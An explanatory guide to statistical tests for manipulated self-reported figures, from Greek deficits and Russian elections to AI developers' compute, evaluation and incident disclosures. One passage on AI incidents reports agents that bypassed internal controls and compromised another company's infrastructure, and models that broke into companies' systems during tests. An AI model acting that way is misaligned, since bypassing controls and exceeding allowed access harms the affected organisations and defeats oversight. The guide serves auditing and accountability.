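# Detecting manipulated self-reported figures, and how to check what AI developers disclose

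## What a self-reported figure is and why it may be wrong

A self-reported figure is a number that a party publishes about its own conduct or performance. Governments publish their own growth, inflation and debt, companies publish their sales and emissions, and AI developers publish their models' test scores. Outsiders can rarely observe the underlying quantity, so they have to decide how far to trust the number. Economists, statisticians and auditors have developed methods for finding distorted figures, such as testing the digits of published numbers and comparing reported economic growth with satellite images of night lights. Some of these methods can also be applied to the figures AI developers report for the computing power they use, their evaluation results and the number of their safety incidents.

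Outsiders depend on self-reported figures because the reporting body holds the raw data. In *Many shades of wrong*, a study of how governments manipulate statistics, Aragão and Linsi (2022) observe that governments want good numbers and that only the administrations they control have the data needed to calculate them. A country's balance of payments, the record of its transactions with the rest of the world, draws on data from customs, ports, immigration offices, bank regulators, tax authorities and the central bank, so no outsider can repeat the collection. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem, in which government lacks information that AI companies hold.

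Whoever reports a figure can benefit directly from making it look better. By 2007 the official consumer price index determined the payments due on 39 percent of Argentina's public debt, so a lower inflation figure saved the government money. Aragão and Linsi reviewed earlier detection studies and identified three circumstances that encourage manipulation: a fixed numerical target set from outside, an approaching election, and financial trouble. A legal threshold for computing power is also a fixed numerical target set from outside.

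### Four sources of error

A published figure can be wrong for four reasons, which call for different tests.

- Fabrication is publishing a number that someone invented or altered. In the 1970s the leader of the Central African Republic ordered an extra million people added to a census that had counted about two million, a case in Georgiou (2021), *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it*.
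- Selective reporting is publishing true results because they look good and leaving out the rest. In 2005, according to press accounts that Georgiou cites, the US Justice Department dropped a news release about police treating Black and Hispanic drivers more aggressively in traffic stops, and put the report online where journalists did not find it.
- Redefinition is changing what counts, so that the number improves while the facts stay the same. New York undercounted COVID-19 deaths among nursing home residents by as much as half because it left out residents who died in hospital, according to HRDAG's *Lies, Damned Lies and Official Statistics*, from a group of statisticians who work on human rights.
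- Honest mistake covers errors that nobody intended. Two countries with capable statistical offices often publish different totals for the same trade between them.

Redefinition can be hard to tell apart from ordinary practice, because statistical standards often allow several methods. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation by Damgaard and Elkjær of what foreign investors held in unlisted Danish companies, which ranged from 22 to 156 percent of Danish GDP depending on which accepted method they used. A government that chooses a method because of the result it gives has distorted the figure without breaking a rule. Sometimes those who report a figure also write the rules for it. The European Union's definition of government debt leaves out unpaid bills to suppliers, and according to a press account quoted by Georgiou, treasury representatives of the member states refused to change it after statisticians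 asked them to in 2013.

Fabrication may not be the usual form of manipulation. Aragão and Linsi studied manipulation in Argentina, Brazil and Greece and found few cases in which officials published a number they knew no legitimate method could produce. More often, officials supplied a convenient guess where nobody knew the true value, or chose a convenient method. They also rearranged the underlying transactions so that a correct calculation gave a flattering result. This last practice falls outside all four sources of error because the number itself is accurate. All three governments were caught, so these cases cannot show how common each practice is in general, but they are a good reason to test for more than invented numbers.

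### What the tests can catch

Some tests need only the published numbers. They look for signs that figures were invented or nudged, such as unnatural digit patterns or too many values just on the favorable side of a threshold. Other tests need an independent signal, meaning evidence about the same quantity that the reporting party neither produces nor controls. In *Governments Manipulate Data*, Frey (2021) argues for supporting alternative data producers for this reason, and lists black-market data and satellite measurements of light among the sources that governments find hard to control.

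An independent signal may be a second measurement of the same thing or a proxy, something measurable that moves with the quantity of interest. Night lights are a proxy for economic output. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is a proxy for what the model can do, and *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, analyzes it as one. So compute is both a figure that someone may want to check and a proxy for something harder to measure.

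| Source of error | Test on the numbers alone | Comparison with a proxy | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Often, given many numbers or a nearby threshold | If the distortion is large | Yes |
| Selective reporting | Seldom, since each published number is genuine | If the proxy also covers what the party left out | If the second search covers the omitted cases |
| Redefinition | Seldom, though a sudden break in a series is a hint | If the distortion is large | If the second measurer keeps the original definition |
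| Honest mistake | If the number is plainly absurd | If the mistake is large | Yes |

Selective reporting is the hardest to catch, because a checker can confirm every published number and still miss it. To catch it, the checker needs to know what the party measured but did not publish, or make those measurements independently.

Comparing a self-reported figure with an outside source can reveal a gap, but not whether it was deliberate. Jordan told the International Monetary Fund that its economy was growing by about 5 percent a year in 1996 and 1997, then revised the figure to about 1 percent in 1998. Georgiou lists this among cases of manipulation, but a bad survey could also explain a revision of that size. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of manipulation, because honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the truth. Studies that Aragão and Linsi review find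 such a pattern in the European Union, where first releases of public debt figures tend to be lower than the final ones. Even a consistent pattern can have an innocent cause, such as bills that always arrive late, so it doesn't prove manipulation.

Every test also makes errors of its own. A false positive is an honest figure that the test flags as suspicious. Detection power is the chance that the test notices a distortion of a given size. In symbols:

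false positive rate = P(flag | the figure is honest)

detection power at size *d* = P(flag | a distortion of size *d*)

A test that flags 5 percent of honest figures will produce about ten false positives when run on 200 of them. A test's power, which is its chance of flagging a manipulated figure, matters most when the test finds nothing. Suppose a proxy for output normally differs from the honest figure by up to 10 percent in either direction. A government that overstates its output by 3 percent will usually pass a test based on that proxy, so passing is almost no evidence of honesty.

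### The order of work

Checking a self-reported figure works best in a fixed order: stating the exact claim, identifying which way the reporter has an incentive to skew it, testing the number on its own, comparing it with outside evidence, and then weighing the results. Argentina's inflation figures are an example of how to do this.

The index measured consumer prices in Greater Buenos Aires, although the government used it as its national headline figure. Establishing what a figure measures comes first because many apparent contradictions are between two different quantities with the same name. The government had an incentive to understate inflation because it had indexed debt and it was an election year. It helps to record the expected direction before looking at any results, since a checker who accepts an anomaly in either direction will eventually find one.

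Testing the number alone takes little effort and needs no outside data, but here a monthly index yielded only twelve values a year, far too few for a test on digits. Comparing the index with outside data was much more informative. Subnational agencies calculated their own price indexes for Rosario and Santa Fe, and Aragão and Linsi show that these moved closely with the official Buenos Aires index until 2007, when it began to diverge from both.

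Prices can rise faster in one city than in another, so a gap alone would not prove manipulation. But the gap appeared just as the government replaced the official in charge of the index, in January 2007. Her successors changed the sources for health insurance and hotel prices, and soon began systematically excluding any price that had risen by more than 15 percent. The timing, the direction of the gap and the known mechanism all suggest manipulation, and evidence of this kind is rarely stronger.

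### The three figures AI developers report

Figures for computing power describe either training compute or capacity. Training compute is measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). Capacity is the chips and electrical power a company has available. Companies announce capacity to investors and the press, but the leading ones mostly don't disclose the training compute of their newest models.

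Developers publish evaluation results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. These results include scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and findings on whether the model could help with dangerous activities such as building a biological weapon.

Almost no counts of AI safety incidents are public. A safety incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted bounds in a way that could have caused harm. The public learns about incidents largely from company announcements and outside researchers. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its agents had bypassed internal controls and compromised the infrastructure of the AI startup Hugging Face. It also mentions a report by Anthropic that some of its Claude models had broken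 into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers also report near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Four laws bear on these figures in late 2026, and two of them have yet to take effect.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute. The EU's AI Office can ask to see this documentation, but the public cannot. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model for large-scale risks and report serious incidents, and that the AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

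California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires developers of these models with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. It also requires all developers of these models, regardless of revenue, to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

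New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments to the act bring it into line with the Californian law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

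Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, sets the same 72-hour limit, and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires machine-readable risk summaries, to make developers' claims about their models easier to verify.

None of the three state laws requires developers to publish a model's training compute or its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Incident reports stay confidential. The states will release only anonymized totals, in California from 2027, in New York from 2028 and in Illinois by 2029, so readers will not be able to tell how many incidents each developer had. Merken and Scarcella point out that a company that discovers alarming behavior in testing, before any harm occurs, may have no clear duty under US law to tell the public.

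There is even less checking. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group, objects that California's SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The legislature seems to have recognized part of the problem, because SB 53 tells the state's technology department, when it reviews the definition of a covered model, to aim for one that parties other than the developer can verify.

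### Which way each incentive pushes

A high capability score helps sell the model, so a checker should look for reasons the published number might be too high.

The incentive reverses when a developer reports how dangerous its model is. The developer usually wants to report that the model cannot do much harm, since a worrying result can bring delay, extra safeguards and official attention. The concern is therefore that the evaluators found too little danger, perhaps because they did not try hard enough to bring out the model's best performance. But evidence that a model is dangerous is also evidence that it is capable, and some customers and investors will read it that way, which weakens the incentive to report little danger.

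A developer may have reason to overstate or understate its compute, depending on the audience. Investors may take a large number as a sign of strength. With a regulator, the same developer may prefer a small one, because crossing 10^25 FLOP in Europe or 10^26 in the American states brings new duties. The incentive to understate is strong only near a threshold, since a developer far above it gains little by slightly lowering its figure. Two very different numbers from one company may also both be accurate, because the investor may have heard about the capacity of all its data centers and the regulator about the training of a single model. A developer that wants to understate its compute is more likely to redefine the total, for instance by leaving out later rounds of training. The three state laws try to prevent this by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original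 run.

Developers want to report few incidents, and the easiest way to do that is not to look for them. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than a careless competitor with equally safe models, so it would look worse if both published their counts.

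## Testing the digits of published numbers

The easiest way to check self-reported figures is to look at their digits. The digits in many honest datasets follow a known pattern, which people who invent or adjust numbers often fail to reproduce. The best-known pattern is Benford's law, under which low first digits are more common than high ones. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed it in 1881, the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938, and auditors now use it to look for fraud in accounts.

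The first digit here means the first one that isn't zero, so it is 4 for both 4,200 and 0.042. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number's first digit is *d* is

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30 percent of numbers therefore begin with 1, and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9.

### Why low first digits are common

Steady growth produces this pattern, as Harford explains in *Look out for No. 1* (2011). An economy's output must double to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, but it needs to grow only 11 percent to get from 9 billion to 10 billion. At 5 percent growth a year, output takes about 47 years to grow tenfold. Its first digit is 1 for about 14 of those years, or 30 percent of the time, and 9 for only about 2 years.

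Numbers collected at a single moment can follow the law for a similar reason. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, the stretch from 1 to 2 makes up 30.1 percent of the stretch from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 10 to 20 makes up the same share of the stretch from 10 to 100. If numbers are spread fairly smoothly over several tenfold ranges, as a government's budget items are when they range from thousands to billions, about 30.1 percent of them will begin with 1. Changing the currency makes no difference, because it moves every number the same distance along the scale. Adult heights in centimeters don't follow the law, because they cover only a small part of one tenfold range, so nearly all of them begin with 1.

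### Running the test

The checker collects every figure of the relevant kind, leaving out numbers that cannot vary freely, such as years. The next step is to count the first digits and compare each count with the expected one, which is the Benford probability times the number of figures. The chi-square statistic combines the nine differences:

chi-square = sum over the nine digits of (observed − expected)² / expected

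When honest data follow Benford's law, the chi-squared statistic exceeds 15.5 only 5 percent of the time, so 15.5 is the usual critical value. In an invented example, a ministry has published 200 spending figures.

| First digit | Benford probability | Expected count | Observed count | (observed − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 60.2 | 45 | 3.84 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.2 | 32 | 0.29 |
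| 3 | 12.5% | 25.0 | 27 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 19.4 | 22 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 15.8 | 20 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 13.4 | 17 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 11.6 | 14 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 10.2 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 9.2 | 11 | 0.37 |

The last column adds up to a chi-square of 7.9, so the ministry's figures pass the test, even though they contain a quarter fewer 1s than the law implies. With the same proportions in 1,000 figures, chi-square would be five times as large, about 39.5, and the figures would clearly fail.

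Because chi-square depends so much on the number of figures, many auditors prefer the mean absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the average gap between the observed share of each digit and its Benford share. In the example it is 0.020, or 2 percentage points. Under a widely used rule from the accounting researcher Mark Nigrini, anything above 0.015 is a failure, so the ministry fails this test even though it passes the chi-square test.

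Nigrini's fixed limit is misleading here because the MAD of honest data shrinks as the collection grows. *Severe Testing of Benford's Law* (Cerqueti and Lupi, 2022) derives an average of about 0.235 divided by the square root of the number of figures. For 200 figures that is 0.017, so a typical honest collection of this size would fail Nigrini's test. Cerqueti and Lupi recommend subtracting this expected value from the measured MAD, which leaves the ministry with an excess of only 0.004.

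Their results also make it possible to calculate detection power. A distortion that shifts the digit shares by 0.015 on average raises the expected chi-square value by about 0.0238 for every figure in the collection. The noncentral chi-square distribution then gives the chance that the value exceeds 15.5.

| Number of figures | Average MAD of honest data | Chance of detecting the distortion |
|---|---|---|
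| 40 | 0.037 | 8% |
| 130 | 0.021 | 19% |
| 200 | 0.017 | 28% |
| 500 | 0.011 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 96% |

The first row is only approximate. Cerqueti and Lupi use at least 110 figures because a smaller set of unmanipulated figures would contain fewer than five 9s on average, too few for the chi-square calculation to be reliable.

### The Greek deficit figures

EU governments report their deficits and debts to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and euro members are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. Greece joined the euro in 2001. *The Greek data crises* recounts that a May 2000 report put Greece's 1999 deficit at 1.6 percent of GDP, and that revisions eventually raised it to 5.8 percent.

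The second crisis came in 2009. In the spring, Greece reported a planned deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP for that year, and in October it changed the figure to 12.5 percent. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes part of this increase to the economic crisis and overspending in an election year. The 2008 figure is better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Greece revised its reported deficit from 5.0 to 7.7 percent. City AM's *Greece's 2009 deficit is revised up for third time* reports that Eurostat later put the 2009 deficit at 15.4 percent.

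In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011) tested the data that member states had sent to Eurostat against Benford's law and found that Greece's data deviated the most among euro states. According to Muller (2011), in *How Benford's law could have prevented the Greek disaster*, they used about 130 values per country per year over eleven years, including total debt, cash reserves and civil servants' pensions. The Greek data for 2000, the year before the country joined the euro, looked especially odd.

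This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some country always comes last in a ranking, and by 2011 it was widely known which one to suspect. Harford notes that Romania, Latvia and Belgium also had abnormal digits, while Portugal, Italy and Spain passed. With a single year of 130 figures, the test has only about a 19 percent chance of detecting the distortion in the table above. Across 27 countries and eleven years, a 5 percent false positive rate would flag about 15 country-years even if every government were honest. Pooling the eleven years gives each country about 1,430 figures, which is enough in principle, but a country's debt changes little from one year to the next, so these figures carry less information than 1,430 independent ones would.

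The follow-up study *Deficit versus social statistics* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2014) had a better design. It compared each country's deficit data with its social security statistics, which governments have less reason to manipulate because EU deficit monitoring doesn't cover them. In all but one of 27 member states, the social security statistics were considerably closer to Benford's law. A careless statistical office should produce poor figures of both kinds, so carelessness alone is a less likely explanation. But the digits of the two kinds of data may also differ naturally, for instance if one covers a wider range of sizes.

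Neither study could show that anyone intended to deceive. Evidence about intent came from the Commission's investigation, which found that Greek officials had exchanged some figures by phone without written records and that the statistical institute was not independent of the finance ministry. EUobserver's *EU report slams Greece over false statistics* quotes the Commission on "deliberate misreporting" by the Greek authorities in 2009. A digit test might have led to an earlier investigation, although Eurostat had no power to audit national accounts at the time.

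### Last digits and round percentages

Last digits are more useful for detecting election fraud than first digits, which are a poor guide because polling stations serve similar numbers of voters and their counts cover a narrow range. When a polling station counts several hundred votes, the last digit is practically random, so each digit should appear about 10 percent of the time. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, showed that this pattern holds for a wide variety of distributions, as long as the counts vary by more than about ten votes and few are very small. People who make up numbers tend to favor some digits over others, even when they have an incentive to choose randomly.

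Beber and Scacco first checked Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, where nobody suspected fraud, and found each final digit about equally often across 5,976 wards. They then entered the numbers from the handwritten result sheets of all 204 wards in Plateau state, Nigeria, for the 2003 presidential election. Far too many of these numbers ended in 0. An honest count would produce final digits as uneven as those in the total votes less than once in 10,000 times.

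The zeros may have an innocent explanation, since a tired official might round a count. When Beber and Scacco left out the numbers ending in 0, the remaining deviation was not statistically significant. They had also expected invented numbers to contain too few repeated digits, such as 44, but did not find this.

Testing percentages avoids the problem of rounded counts. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer Percentages as Electoral Falsification Fingerprints*, studied seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. They counted the stations where turnout or the winner's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Russian polling stations report only ballot counts, so an official who rounds the counts would get a whole percentage only by chance. An official who wants 70 percent turnout among 974 registered voters has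 to report 682 ballots, which isn't a round number.

To find out how many whole percentages chance would produce, Kobak and colleagues simulated each election 10,000 times. They kept each polling station's size and let every simulated voter decide independently, with probabilities matching that station's actual result. The real counts of whole percentages for 2000 and 2003 fell within the simulated range. In every election from 2004 on, the real count exceeded all 10,000 simulations, by around 1,000 stations in most years and almost 2,000 in 2008.

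An innocent explanation for the excess of whole percentages in Russian election results is hard to believe. Percentages ending near .5, such as 70.5, showed no excess, and neither did whole percentages in recent elections in Spain, Germany and Poland. Most of the Russian excess came from 15 of the 83 regions, and it appeared mainly at values above 70 percent. But the method cannot measure how many votes officials falsified, because a dishonest station may report a fractional percentage and some of the ballots at a flagged station may be genuine.

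### Honest data that fail and fraud that passes

With enough figures, honest data can fail a Benford test because of trivial deviations. Cerqueti and Lupi tested the times between 19,451 earthquakes and got a first-digit chi-square of 53, far above the critical value, although the mean absolute deviation was only 0.005. With a large collection, testers therefore need to judge the size of the deviation as well as its statistical significance. Cerqueti and Lupi also examined some 967,000 expense payments by the state of Oklahoma, where the first two digits were too often 10, 15, 20 or 25. This deviation was large enough to matter, but people often pay round amounts for ordinary reasons.

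Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) wrote *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They warn that the error rates of such tests are unknown for elections, because nobody has an exact model of how honest results should look. An odd pattern may only mean that the test's assumptions don't hold in that election.

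Fraudsters can also pass the test. Harford mentions that the monthly returns reported by Bernard Madoff, who ran an investment fraud, were compatible with Benford's law. Madoff may not have tried to make them fit, but someone who knows the test can easily prepare for it.

Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, simulated a fabricator who chooses the first digits of made-up numbers according to the law. In collections of 500 numbers, with the false positive rate set at 1 percent, the first-digit chi-square test flagged about 1 percent of the fabrications, no better than chance. The researchers' own tests look at the digits after the first. A combination of several of these tests detected between 8 percent and more than 99 percent of the fabrications, depending on how the fabricator chose the remaining digits.

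Barabesi and colleagues then applied the new tests to customs declarations by two traders whom investigators already considered suspicious. One trader had 290 distinct values and the other had 2,298. For both traders, the first digits fit Benford's law well, but the later digits did not. They treat this as a reason for closer inspection, since legitimate features of a trader's business could also affect the digits.

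### Digit tests on AI disclosures

Benchmark scores fit Benford's law poorly. Suppose an honest developer publishes 40 scores spread evenly between 50 and 99 percent. None of them begins with 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the chi-square statistic is about 98, more than six times the critical value. The test would flag any developer whose models do well. Even if scores did follow the law, a test on 40 of them would detect manipulation only about 8 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent of honest collections it flags by mistake.

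Testing last digits works little better. Suppose the developer invented 10 of the 40 scores, and invented scores end in 0 twice as often as honest ones. The 40 scores would then contain five final zeros on average, compared with four if all were honest. A test that flags eight or more zeros has a false positive rate of 4 percent and would catch this developer only about 12 percent of the time. Honest scores can also fail the test because of how a benchmark is scored. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 points, so every score from a single run, written to one decimal place, ends in 0 or 5.

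A developer can also raise a score from 71.3 to 74.3 without changing the last digit. For training compute and safety incidents, developers publish too few figures to test.

Digit tests could help an auditor who has access to a developer's internal records. The log of computing jobs is the best candidate for a first-digit test, because jobs range from a one-minute trial on a single chip to months of training on thousands of chips. Invoices may also work if they cover many different purchases, but a fixed monthly fee would repeat the same first digit. Power readings from a data center running at a steady load fall in a narrow range, so the auditor should test their last digits instead.

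The test would be reliable only if many records were altered. If someone replaced 10 percent of 5,000 job records with invented ones whose first digits were evenly spread, the chi-square test would detect the change about 92 percent of the time. If they replaced 5 percent, it would detect the change only about 30 percent of the time. A developer might need to delete only a few records to hide a single large training run, and those deletions would barely affect the digits of the remaining records. A developer could also write a program to generate convincing records, and Beber and Scacco acknowledge that their tests only catch numbers that people made up without such help.

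An auditor who can see the records can check a random sample of them, which is a stronger test than studying their digits. For elections, Bochsler and colleagues prefer audits that inspect a random sample of paper ballots and treat the announced outcome as wrong until the sample supports it. An auditor of computing jobs could similarly compare a random sample from the log with the utility's electricity readings, then use digit tests to choose more records to inspect.

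## Looking for clusters at thresholds and series that are too smooth

A reporter often needs to change a number only slightly, and a small change rarely produces unusual digits. A company with a small loss, for example, only has to add a little to its earnings to report a profit. When many reporters move their figures across the same threshold, they leave a gap just on the unfavorable side and an excess just on the favorable side. Economists call the excess bunching, and they can measure it without knowing the true value of any single figure.

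### Measuring the excess and the gap

The checker picks a threshold that brings a reward or a penalty, sorts the reported values into narrow bins with a bin edge at the threshold, and counts the values in each bin. The checker then fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins beside the threshold because manipulation may have changed them. The curve estimates how many values the omitted bins would hold if everyone reported honestly.

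In an invented example, 1,000 factories report their yearly emissions and pay a fine if the figure is above 100 tons. The curve here is a straight line through the two outer bins, while real studies use dozens of bins.

| Reported emissions (tons) | Factories | Smooth curve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–95 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 95–100 | 85 | 58 | +27 |
| 100–105 | 31 | 56 | −25 |
| 105–110 | 54 | 54 | 0 |

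About 25 factories seem to have moved from just above the limit to just below it. A simple statistic shows whether chance could produce such a gap. It compares the count *n* in one bin with the counts *a* and *b* in the bins on either side:

z = (n − (a + b)/2) / √(n + (a + b)/4)

This statistic is slightly simplified from one in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997). For the factories between 100 and 105 tons, z is (31 − 69.5)/√65.75, or −4.7. Chance alone gives a value below −1.64 about 5 percent of the time. This z is a little too far below zero because one of the two neighboring bins contains the factories that moved. Comparing the count with the curve's 56 instead gives a z of about −3.2, which chance alone is still very unlikely to produce.

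The result can depend heavily on the width of the bins. *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation* (Lahr, 2014) also points out that the statistic assumes the counts follow a straight line near the threshold, which is wrong if the distribution peaks there. Lahr retested American company earnings with a method that sets the amount of smoothing from the data. Many of the discontinuities that earlier studies had reported became much less significant, and some disappeared.

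### Company profits just above zero

Burgstahler and Dichev used their statistic on company earnings and found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits. De la Rosa and Niebuhr (*Loss aversion and the zero-earnings discontinuity*, 2019) measured the effect in 189,598 quarterly reports by listed American companies from 1985 to 2018. They divided each company's profit by its assets, sorted the results into bins 0.1 percentage points wide, and fitted a curve to the bin counts, excluding the bins around zero. There were 2,579 fewer losses of up to 1 percent of assets than the curve predicted, and 2,202 more profits of up to 1 percent.

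The main objection is that people also change their real behavior to reach a target. Marathon finishing times cluster just before each full hour, according to a study that de la Rosa and Niebuhr cite, and nobody suspects misreporting, because runners speed up when a round number is within reach. Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, suggest that a company close to breaking even may likewise work harder. They looked for accounting adjustments that managers can influence, such as estimates of how much customers will eventually pay. If these adjustments caused the gap, companies with small profits should have made larger ones than companies with small losses, but both groups had made unusually large adjustments.

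Comparing a reported figure with a related quantity that is harder to adjust on paper can help separate effort from accounting. In *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022) compared companies' yearly profits with their cash flow from operations. Extra sales should raise both, while a generous estimate of future payments raises only profit. They calculate that about 15 percent of company-years moved from loss to profit, but only about 4 percent moved from negative to positive cash flow, and conclude that accounting explains most of the shift.

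The 15 percent figure is rough. The quarterly study implies that only about 1.4 percent of reports moved. The estimates probably differ because de la Rosa and Niebuhr looked only within 1 percent of zero, while Gibbs and colleagues used a search procedure to decide how far the manipulation extended. The comparison with cash also misses some distortions. Most of the more than 400 executives that Graham et al. (2005) surveyed would rather take a real action that might hurt the company later than adjust the accounts.

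A change in the rules also helps separate the explanations. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) found that the gap vanished soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened American rules on company accounts. Stricter accounting rules give nobody a reason to work less hard, so the timing favors misreporting. The timing also weakens an objection in *Earnings Management?* (Durtschi and Easton, 2005) that the gap may come from how researchers select companies and adjust for their size. *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) argues that those choices did not change in 2002. It also stresses that a gap shows that some companies acted to reach the target but does not identify them.

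### Chinese cities and blue-sky days

Chinese cities had a strong incentive to report clean air. From 2006 to 2010 the central government gave a city full marks for air quality if at least 85 percent of its days were "blue-sky days", with a pollution index no higher than about 100. Cities measured and reported their own pollution. A city needed only 12 valid hours of readings to calculate a day's average for coarse particles (PM10), so it could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

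Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested ten years of daily figures, from 2001 to 2010. They used a test by the economist Justin McCrary, which fits a separate curve on each side of the threshold and compares their heights where they meet:

jump = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below)

The jump should be near zero if the data are honest and negative if pollution was underreported. The test needs a quantity that has no natural jump at the threshold. The official index is unsuitable because the formula that converts pollution into index points changes slope at certain values, so Ghanem and Zhang obtained the confidential pollutant concentrations used to calculate the index.

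In their 2013 draft, Ghanem and Zhang found a suspicious jump in PM10 in 61 cities, about half of the total, when chance would produce five or six. The test flagged only 26 cities for sulfur dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky. When they moved the threshold to values that carried no reward, the jumps almost entirely disappeared.

Cities can also meet the target honestly, by closing factories for a few days. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would produce a cluster of days below the limit but no sharp jump at it. Cities cannot control the wind, so some days would still end up just above the limit.

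They also compared neighboring cities on days with similar weather, using visibility readings from weather stations as a proxy for pollution. In nine of 13 pairs, the two cities reported different pollution levels under the same conditions. The differences appeared mostly on clear days with little wind, when residents would have believed a low pollution figure.

A jump does not show how many days a city misreported. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020), a later study, uses a different method to estimate that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of its reported blue-sky days each year. The jump test also misses a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole distribution without creating a jump.

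### Counts that vary too little

People who invent a series of numbers often make it too smooth. Daily deaths from a disease go up and down by chance even when the risk stays the same. If each person in a large country has a small, independent chance of dying on a given day, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals its mean. Real counts usually vary more than that, because infections come in clusters and offices report fewer deaths on weekends. A series whose variance is much smaller than its mean is therefore suspicious.

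Kobak, who also worked on the Russian election study, applied this test to COVID-19 figures in *Underdispersion* (2022). In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793 daily deaths, with a mean of 794.7 and a variance of 10.6. In a million simulated weeks with the same mean, the variance was that low seven times. The United States had a mean of 1,656.9 in the same week and a variance above 130,000.

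A checker can run the test without a simulation. If seven daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, their variance will be less than about 27 percent of their mean only 5 percent of the time. With twelve monthly counts, the cutoff is about 42 percent.

Kobak screened 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. To limit false positives, Kobak flagged a country only if it failed the test in at least 15 weeks or in four consecutive weeks. An honest country would have about a 0.0007 chance of being flagged. Kobak flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts, as well as 82 of Russia's 85 regions but none of the 60 public health jurisdictions in the United States.

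Smooth figures could have an innocent cause, such as laboratories that process the same maximum number of tests every day. Kobak considers this unlikely, because the smoothness was mostly in deaths, which were far fewer than cases. Officials may also have spread a backlog evenly over several days without hiding any cases or deaths. Better evidence of concealment comes from excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above the normal level. Eight of the ten countries with the highest ratio of excess deaths to reported COVID-19 deaths had failed the variance test.

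A country that passes the test may still be hiding deaths. If officials left out half of all deaths at random, the remaining counts would still follow a Poisson distribution, so the test would not detect the omission.

### Training compute near the legal thresholds

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a bunching test at either legal threshold for training compute, 10^25 FLOP in Europe and 10^26 in the American states. The research organization Epoch AI has searched for models above 10^25 FLOP and listed some it found just below, including Llama-3 70B. A single model just below the threshold proves little. Meta released Llama-3 70B more than a year before the European duties applied, for example, and three months later released a much larger model that was well over the threshold.

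A test would need many models close to the threshold. Suppose a checker counts the models within a factor of two of the threshold, and honest developers' models would fall above and below it equally often. The table gives the number of models needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting avoidance, with a false positive rate of 5 percent. The last column is for a checker who has only outside estimates, about a third of which are wrong by more than a factor of two.

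| Share of models just above the threshold that move below it | Models needed with exact figures | Models needed with rough estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 23 | about 1,500 |
| One quarter | about 100 | about 6,000 |
| One tenth | about 620 | about 38,000 |

Public data are almost useless for this test because Epoch AI has to estimate the compute of many models from limited information. Errors in these estimates move models across the threshold in both directions, which fills in the gap that the test looks for.

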